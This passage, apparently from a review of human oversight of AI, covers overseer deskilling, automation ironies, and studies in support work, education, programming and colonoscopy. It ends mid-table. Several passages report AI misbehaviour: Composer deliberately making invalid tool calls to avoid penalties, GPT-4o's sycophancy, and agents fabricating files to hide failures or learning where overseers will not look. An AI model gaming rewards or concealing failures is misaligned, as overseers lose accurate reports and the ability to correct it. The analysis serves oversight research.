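To look for longer-term effects, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year. The report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse".

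Anthropic's evidence that skills may atrophy is what people said in interviews. It did not test anyone's coding or reviewing ability, and it doesn't report how many interviewees shared the worry. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond, and they were not anonymous to their employer. In the session records, people stepped in less over time. Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per session, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People therefore got less practice at directing the work, though Claude may also have needed less direction.

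The interviews do offer a plausible account of how supervision could suffer. One engineer explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading code and documentation that turn out to be irrelevant to the problem but build a picture of how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less along the way. Someone may need that wider picture to notice when a neat solution will break something elsewhere. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as clever in a dangerous way, like the work of a talented junior colleague, and it took experience to see the danger.

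Another engineer worried less about losing skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely, which is a direct example of the paradox. A senior engineer felt protected by having learned to program "the hard way" but would have worried more earlier in their career, which is Bainbridge's point about generations. Some senior staff also noticed that junior colleagues brought them fewer questions, although one thought the juniors were learning faster as a result.

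Other employees disagreed. One thought that trying out ideas faster had sped up learning. Another admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed. Relearning a skill later may be fine for someone who can spend a month on a programming language, but it would not help an overseer who has to decide today whether to stop an agent and may not recognise that she needs the skill.

More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. So at that stage, most people at Anthropic believed they were still checking Claude closely. The survey can't show whether they were checking it well, or whether they would keep doing so as Claude improved.

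### How training could make it worse

So far the damage is to the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it could also spread to the AI system, because developers train models partly on how people respond to them:

1. An overseer who is tired, or who has come to depend on the system, approves fluent output without examining it.
2. The developer's data records her approval as a success.
3. Training on that data favours output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.
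4. The next version's output invites even less scrutiny, so she approves still more easily.

They call this loop "potential", and its links have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

The Claude Code experiment supports the claim that people approve things they have not properly examined, at least for permission requests. It is less certain whether months of dependence have the same effect.

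Developers turn users' reactions into training data. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe doing this for Composer, the coding model in the editor Cursor. They convert users' responses to each released version into rewards, train on them and can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code after such training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Better code would produce both changes, but so would less careful users or code whose faults were harder to see. They don't mention using clicks on permission requests as a reward, so this evidence concerns a broader kind of approval than Anthropic tested.

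Qwen's developers do something similar with users' comments. An automated judge labelled more than half a million exchanges from coding sessions. Excluding opening requests, it rated 20.0% of users' reactions as negative, 3.5% as positive and 76.6% as neutral, partly because satisfied users tend to move on without giving praise. The developers' preferred training method teaches the model to avoid behaviour that drew a negative reaction and to reproduce behaviour that drew a neutral one. If a user overlooks an error, the judge will probably rate the reaction as neutral, and the model will learn to repeat the error.

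Whether training favours output that is easy to approve depends on which errors reviewers overlook. Suppose an alert reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. If training penalises every caught error equally, it discourages obvious errors one and a half times as strongly as subtle ones. If she catches 60% of obvious errors and only 10% of subtle ones when tired, the ratio rises to six. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how tiredness can push a model further towards subtle errors, which happens when it lowers the catch rate for subtle errors by a larger proportion than the rate for obvious ones. If it lowered both rates by the same proportion, the model would learn more slowly, but training would not favour subtle errors any more than before.

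There is good evidence that models exploit gaps in this kind of signal. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The developers noticed and fixed both problems.

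A more public failure came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal. More generally, training on human approval can reward persuasiveness over correctness. But ordinary users' preferences were enough to produce this failure, and nothing suggests that the people who rated GPT-4o were tired or had lost any skill.

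The step that closes the loop is conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to train one model on approvals from tired or dependent overseers and another on approvals from alert ones, then check whether new overseers scrutinise the first model's output less. Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence of this kind.

Other forces push against the loop. Bad code eventually breaks, and Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get real work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. Their argument is strongest for faults that show up quickly. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that someone discovers six months later would already have counted as a success. People could see GPT-4o's flattery on their screens, which makes it a reassuring example but also a limited one.

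Mitchell and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that an agent could learn what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and hide failures there. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results. This research makes concealment a concern, but it doesn't show that the agents learned it from their overseers' lapses.

### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their argument. One is that the effects are modest and will fade as people get used to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines.

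They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This real difference weakens the analogy. They also cite self-reported mental decline and brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people using a language model. This evidence is weaker. The recordings came from people writing essays, not overseeing anything, and lower connectivity during a task is not the same as a lasting loss of ability.

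Finally, if agents keep improving quickly, an overseer may learn one system's weaknesses just as a new system with different weaknesses replaces it. They argue instead that agents are improving too fast for cognitive science to keep up, which is a weaker point because people can adapt without waiting for scientists to study them.

Some evidence suggests that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. A study of Claude Code usage that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share grew with experience, passing 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human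 in the Loop Illusion*. They may have learned to ignore routine steps and focus on important ones. Or they may have become complacent, and interrupted more because they were attempting harder tasks. The figures don't show whether they caught more mistakes.

Industrial history supports Mitchell and colleagues better than their own reply does. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on technology, and concluded that after three decades machines had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained. People can learn when to trust a machine, but familiarity alone doesn't give them practice at work they no longer do. The reply therefore shows that nobody should count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that overseers' judgement will keep getting worse.

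### Will better tools fix it?

Another objection is that overseers only need better explanations, records and interfaces. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools. But they argue that an explanation is useful only to someone with the attention and expertise to assess it, and heavy use of AI may wear down both. Explanations can also be wrong, or increase trust that the system hasn't earned, as GPT-4's confident argument about Lojban could have done. And no interface can stop a manager from giving one person too much to review. This reply shows that more information won't be enough.

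The argument is less convincing against tools that take over part of the checking. The automatic check that Anthropic built for Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where people refused 13.6% of them. Insisting on human approval would have been much less safe for this job. Sparing people hundreds of trivial requests might also leave them more attention for the plans they do seem to read.

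The testers also added very little to the automatic check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. The testers had not seen the check's verdicts, so it could not have influenced them. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, the same shared difficulty that Strigini and colleagues described in breast-cancer screening.

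Yet the new arrangement closely resembles the one Bainbridge criticised. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The tool handles the routine cases and leaves the unusual and dangerous ones to someone who has had less practice at judging them. Better tools can mean that fewer errors reach people but that those errors are harder for them to catch.

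### Will better-aligned systems need less checking?

The last objection is that people won't need to be vigilant overseers once developers have trained AI systems to reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that laws and safety policies require oversight now, and that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail in some cases. This is a good answer to anyone who proposes to abandon oversight today, but it doesn't rule out needing less of it later.

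A better system could make people safer even while it made its overseers worse at catching errors. The invented reviewer from earlier misses 30 of the 100 errors in 1,000 answers. If the system improved until it made only 20 errors in the same number of answers, and she became so inattentive that she missed 90% of them, 18 errors would get through instead of 30. If those errors were no more serious than the old ones, the system's improvement would outweigh the decline in her judgement.

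The reviewer's records overstate how much the system has improved. She used to report 70 errors and now reports 2, so the system looks 35 times more reliable when it is only five times more reliable. An organisation that trusted those records might cut back on checking much further than it should, or give the system work where a single error would do far more harm.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that training on people's preferences is not enough on its own to fix poor oversight. People can give low ratings to output that undermines their oversight, but they tend to like fluent, agreeable and confident answers, including ones that make them less sceptical. Their ratings are therefore a poor guide to how well they are overseeing the system. Mitchell and colleagues would accept such training as part of the solution only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of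 oversight quality.

They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which makes human feedback less dependable as a corrective. Training less on human approval weakens the loop that worries Mitchell and colleagues, because a tired overseer's approvals can then distort the model less. But it also leaves fewer points at which a person could catch a mistake that the AI systems share.

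## Whether people learn from AI suggestions or only lean on them

An AI tool that suggested replies to customer support staff at one software company sometimes broke down. During those breakdowns, staff who had used the tool for a few months finished their chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that the help had not worn away their abilities. In two randomised experiments, however, school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot and programmers who used one while learning a new software library did worse on a later test than people who practised without one.

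### A tool that passed on the best workers' habits

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a large company that sells business software. Most of these workers were in the Philippines, and their customers owned small American businesses. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of which the worker spent trying to find out what was wrong.

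The tool used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool's developer trained the model further on past chats labelled by outcome, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Some suggestions were as simple as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", because chats with such phrases tended to turn out well. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and she could use, edit or ignore them. The tool made no suggestions on topics with too little training data.

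The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Two of the developer's employees ran all the training sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. In an average team, the share of workers with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare the change in a worker's results when she got the tool with the change in other workers' results over the same months.

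Managers chose who got the tool first, so this was not a randomised experiment. The workers who eventually got it were already resolving more issues per hour than those who never did. Comparing changes in performance instead of levels deals with much of this problem. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results, although the researchers had no data on its control group and had to use the company's other workers for comparison.

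Access to the tool raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. Most of the improvement was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and workers handled more of them at once, while the share of problems they solved barely changed.

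The most skilled workers gained little or nothing in issues resolved per hour, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool exposed weaker workers to methods the best workers already used. The pattern across topics supports this. The tool saved less time on routine problems such as password resets, which every worker could already handle, than on moderately rare ones, which were common enough for it to learn from but which any one worker had seldom handled.

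### When the suggestions stopped

These gains could all have come from relying on the tool. To find out whether workers had also learned, the researchers studied software outages. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and for a time almost no chats received suggestions.

Compared with chats before workers had access to the tool, chats were 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Part of the larger figure is probably noise, or customers may have asked easier questions during outages, since it would be odd if the tool had taught workers so well that they did better without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both possibilities. Outages were also rare, and because they did not always affect every worker, some of the chats during them may have included suggestions.

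The timing of the effect is more informative than its size. With the tool running, workers sped up almost immediately and then stayed at about the same level. During outages one month after getting the tool, workers were hardly faster than before they had it, but by three months they were clearly faster even during outages. This pattern would be expected if the suggestions helped at once and workers learned from them slowly.

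Workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month became much faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them showed no improvement, even after long exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that trying out a suggestion lets a worker see how the customer reacts. A worker who never recaps the conversation, for example, will not find out that customers like it. But workers chose for themselves whether to follow the advice, and those who did may have been keener to improve in the first place.

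The outage test measured only how long chats took, and the researchers did not know whether individual chats had solved the customer's problem. A shorter chat could mean that the worker found the fault sooner, or that she asked fewer questions and settled for a worse answer. This ambiguity matters because the best workers in this job tend to ask more questions at the start.

The test also could not show whether workers had become better at noticing the tool's mistakes. The tool made no suggestions during an outage, so a worker who had come to accept all of them, good or bad, would have had no chance to accept a bad one.

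### Experts who follow advice they may not need

Workers used the tool's suggestions, or typed something very similar, 38% of the time on average. This share rose as they gained experience with the tool. Among the third of workers who followed the fewest suggestions at first, the share started below 20% and grew by more than half within five months. Long-serving workers were initially more reluctant than new ones to follow suggestions but caught up over the same period.

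The most skilled workers increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some were relying on the tool too much. When an adequate reply is already on the screen, a worker has less reason to think of a better one. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not separate good suggestions from bad ones, so they could not show that the top workers were accepting the bad ones.

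A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that explanation. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen support workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker workers again gained the most. Among the top fifth of workers, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. Yet these workers used the suggestions less than their colleagues did, and were more sceptical of them in a survey. They also spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation. Ni and colleagues conclude that the assistant probably disrupted good routines, so experts can get worse with AI help even when they still think for themselves.

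The Alibaba assistant worked only in the opening stage of a chat, but it also made workers reply faster and participate more actively in the later stages. This is weaker evidence of learning than the outage results, because the diagnosis and solution drafted with the AI's help were already in the conversation. A worker could keep benefiting from them without having learned anything for the next customer.

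At the software company, workers also began to write more alike. The researchers converted each worker's messages into numerical vectors that represent their meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between high-skill and low-skill workers was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. Before the tool arrived, messages that the same worker wrote in different months had a similarity of about 0.67, so the increase covered about half the distance to that level. The low-skill workers changed their writing more, which suggests that they were moving towards the high-skill workers.

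Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since a change in what customers asked about could also change what workers wrote. Two people can use similar phrases while making different mistakes, so studies of homogenization have to measure more than wording.

The researchers were more concerned about the tool's future training data. Top workers' chats supplied many of the examples it learned from. If those workers increasingly send the tool's own suggestions, later versions will learn partly from the output of earlier ones, and the training data will contain fewer new solutions. When a software update introduces an unfamiliar fault, somebody still has to work out the first fix. They found no sign of decline during the study. Workers who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones. The researchers suggest that companies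 may need to pay people for contributing to training data.

Unlike the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues feared, the call-centre problem could arise with alert, fully skilled workers, as long as they found the suggestions good enough.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

The school experiment comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

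The classes differed only in the practice period. One group had just their textbook and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct answer to every problem and advice on common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
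|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot group's score is the average for students without a chatbot plus the chatbot's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points. GPT Tutor, the guided chatbot, more than doubled practice scores and had no detectable effect on exam scores. It therefore prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores did not turn into extra learning.

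When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. If students absorbed its faulty reasoning and repeated it in the exam, they should have done especially badly on questions that resembled the problems it got wrong. The researchers found no such effect for problems where its reasoning was faulty, but weak evidence of one where it made arithmetic mistakes.

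Bastani and colleagues think the students were mostly copying. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Arithmetic errors and reasoning errors in its answers also lowered practice scores about equally, even though students at this level can check arithmetic more easily than reasoning. In the terms used earlier for overseers, the students' problem looks more like lost practice than learned blind spots.

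The practice results also show over-reliance. According to the researchers' estimates, GPT Base users scored 36 percentage points higher than students with only books on problems the chatbot always got right, but about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. The second figure is rough because it is the sum of two estimates. Still, it suggests that these students would have done better on such problems without seeing the chatbot's answer.

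Later models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. That would raise the practice scores but give students even less reason to work through the problems themselves.

The students misjudged how the AI had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. Overseers may be just as unreliable at judging whether they could manage without the AI.

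During practice, both chatbots narrowed the differences between students, much as the call-centre tool did between workers. In the exam, the differences were as wide as among students who had never used a chatbot. The 30% gain for less skilled support workers was also measured while they had access to the tool, and the outage results did not show separately whether they kept that gain without it.

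One way to limit copying is to restrict when people can get help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study of chess clubs, also by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors. Players who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%. Players who received only automatic help, at times they didn't control, improved by 64%. Bastani compares on-demand help to a jar of cookies in the kitchen, which people find hard to resist even when they know it isn't good for them.

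Another way to help people learn is to change the tasks they do with the AI. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools in which an algorithm chose problems for some students based on their progress and their exchanges with an AI tutor. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

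### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested skills that people need when they check AI-written code. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises and were told to work as fast as possible. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete and correct solutions on request.

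The programmers then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, work out what pieces of code did and explain the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin did not test code writing because they expected remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The 17% gap in the Turkish exam was relative to a low average score, so in percentage points the gap here is about three times as large by either figure.

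The largest difference was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall one, but they have a plausible explanation. The typical programmer in the group without AI ran into three errors during the exercises, compared with one in the AI group. Some errors, such as never waiting for a task to run, came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to learn the ideas that the quiz tested to fix them.

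How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
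| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it all the coding, and scored 26 percentage points higher. People who kept asking the AI to fix or check their work scored lowest. They were also the slowest, so a lack of time on the task doesn't explain their scores. They had relied on the AI for fixing and checking, which an overseer most needs to be good at.

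These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. A programmer who finds the material easy may both ask better questions and do better on the quiz, so the table can't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The experiment also doesn't show what happens over months. Participants received a flat fee and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. At work they might have tried harder to learn it, or deadlines might have pushed them to delegate more.

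### Why copying helped some people learn

The support workers who followed the AI most closely seemed to learn the most, while the programmers who handed their work over to it learned little, perhaps because the two groups were copying different things.

In the call centre, a suggested reply was an example of the skill workers needed to learn. A worker who sends a well-chosen question and reads the customer's answer is practising customer support, even if a machine wrote the question. A programmer who pastes in working code gets no practice at finding out why code fails, and a student who copies an answer does not practise the steps that lead to it. Copying may teach people something when they copy an example of the skill they need and can see the result. This explanation would fit all three studies, though none of them set out to test it.

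The form of an AI's assistance may affect whether an overseer learns from it. Copying the AI's verdict gives her no practice at reaching her own, but a prompt to compare a date with the original document might, if she makes the comparison herself.

The settings also differed in feedback. A customer will usually complain if a suggestion doesn't work. In the school, graders marked the practice problems after the session, too late for a student who had copied a wrong answer to learn from the mistake before the exam. The programmers could run their code at any time, but the assistant's code usually worked at once, so they missed the errors that seem to have taught the other group so much.

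The support workers also kept practising without help. Even when the system was running normally, 30% to 40% of their chats received no suggestions, and workers ignored most of the suggestions that did appear. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, they were still doing the job all day. A tool that handled whole conversations by itself would remove this protection against losing their skills.

Another difference is time. After one month with the tool, workers were hardly any faster during outages, so an hour-long experiment might have missed the benefit. Support work is also repetitive, with 16 topics making up more than 90% of the chats, so workers had many chances to try the same advice again. But time alone is unlikely to explain the results, because chess players with unlimited help improved less than half as much over three months as those with rationed help.

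The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the call-centre researchers measured speed without the tool, while the other two teams measured knowledge. A support worker who had learned to guide conversations quickly might still do badly on a test about payroll taxes.

### From serving customers to checking an AI

The support workers in the call-centre study were serving customers, not overseeing the AI. They could reject its suggestions, but their bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour and problems solved. Nobody counted how many bad suggestions they caught. The study therefore can't show that working with an AI system makes people better at noticing when it is wrong.

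The customer support study offers some evidence that people learn from AI suggestions. The workers took no course in how to write like the company's best workers, yet their habits changed, and some of the change seems to have lasted after the suggestions stopped. The effect was strongest among those who had followed the advice most closely. If the same is true of overseers, the AI will most influence the judgement of those who already agree with it most. Overseers may also accept more of its suggestions over time, as even the top support workers did.

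These benefits are less likely to carry over to AI oversight. The customer-support tool could teach useful habits because the company already had excellent support workers and could tell from its records which chats had gone well. GPT Tutor likewise depended on teachers who knew the answers. Overseers often have to check AI output because nobody has an answer key. If the AI does work that nobody in the organisation does well, its developers have no experts from whom to copy good checking habits.

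Even a company with excellent staff can teach the wrong thing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products change quickly, a tool trained on old chats could promote outdated practices. If a payroll rule changes and the tool keeps suggesting the old answer, a worker who has learned that answer well will give it quickly. She would be a success by the measure used in the outage test, but as an overseer she would share the tool's error even when it was switched off.

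The two experiments tested skills closer to those an overseer needs, and their results are worse. Students accepted arithmetic errors that they could probably have caught, and programmers who had used AI were worse at finding bugs. But neither experiment tested whether people who learned with an AI system later missed more of that system's mistakes than people who learned without it.

Some customer support workers oversee an AI system directly. In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent handle the more standardised chats on its shopping platform Taobao while workers supervised it and answered other customers. The workers could take over at any time, and an algorithm alerted them to chats that seemed to be going wrong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 workers who had this arrangement with 345 who handled every chat without the agent.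 Alibaba had assigned workers to the two groups at random.

Customers gave lower ratings to the kinds of chat that the AI agent handled. Workers who stepped in maintained the quality of service when the algorithm had reported a problem that the AI couldn't solve, but they were less successful when it had reported a frustrated customer. In those chats they also tried less hard, sending fewer messages and doing less to find information or offer solutions. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative tended to do so earlier, when the customer was less annoyed, and limited the damage better.

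Pay might explain some of the lack of effort, since the company paid for these chats by volume, apparently without the quality bonus that applied to the workers' other chats. But workers did make an effort with the technical problems, which were paid the same way. Wang and colleagues put more weight on timing, because the alert often came too late to save much.

The arrangement let workers keep practicing on the more difficult chats, and with the AI agent taking some of the load, they gave those chats more attention. Wang and colleagues warn that making people full-time supervisors might improve the AI-handled chats but wear the supervisors out and erode their skills. Their experiment ran for only 17 days and did not test anyone's ability to work unaided, which clinical researchers have examined more directly.

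## How clinicians judge with AI advice and after it is removed

Doctors who work with AI may follow its advice when it is wrong, and when it is absent they may do worse than if they had never used it. These risks are separate, so evidence about one is of little use for judging the other. For example, a radiologist who reads scans as well as ever on her own may still accept a bad suggestion from the AI.

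*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But doctors may misjudge how AI affects their skills, just as the Turkish students misjudged how a chatbot had affected their learning.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with a lower risk of bowel cancer. Detection software marks anything in the live video that looks like a growth.

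Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors had AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool.

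The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience, so they had learned the skill long before the software existed.

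In the 734 later examinations that used AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. This was no better than the doctors' rate before they had AI, but about three points higher than their rate in the later examinations without it. Looking only at the later period would therefore suggest that AI had improved detection.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the control groups may already be used to it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. She considers the suspicion hard to support unless someone checks which trials' doctors had used AI before. Zhou's point is fair, but the warning applies to any study of overseers, because people who use AI every day may not provide a true unassisted baseline when they switch it off for a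 test.

### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 after. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work could have given doctors less time or made them more tired.

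The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. That would have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI, and would help explain why the AI examinations did no better than the earlier unassisted ones. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, both of which should have raised the rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which should have lowered it. The study adjusted for age and sex, but this accounts for only some of the differences, and the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

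Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. It also doesn't report withdrawal times, meaning how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Without them, readers can't tell whether the doctors rushed or looked just as long and saw less.

The fall was also very uneven. Among the 14 male doctors, the detection rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among the five women, it went from 37.5% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more examinations. The five women account for roughly two-thirds of that shortfall. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell the furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since unusually good results are usually followed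 by more ordinary ones.

Still, the rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview published in The Hospitalist that the consistency of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of ability. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study of the same title, proposed a more favourable version of this idea, which they call "skill reallocation". On this view, when software reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel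 wall or deciding which growths matter. They write that the Polish study shows this already happening. But the study did not measure how well the doctors exposed the bowel wall or judged growths, so it can't show that they used their attention to do either better.

In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. They take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. A doctor who keeps this habit when the AI is off will find fewer growths, even if she can still recognise them as well as before.

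In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. They put detection software in half the examination rooms at one Japanese centre and followed 4,712 matched patients over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others stayed about the same.

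An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the Japanese result reassuring. It contrasts the result with a Polish decline "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but all the Polish doctors were highly experienced. The editorial acknowledges that the Japanese team included developers of the software. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

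Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI and only 16 in an equally large group they examined with it. They suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways that the matching didn't account for. That seems the likelier explanation for such large tumours, though the study can't rule out that the software distracted doctors.

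A Norwegian study comes closest to directly testing what happens after AI is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) measuring five millimetres or more.

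| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
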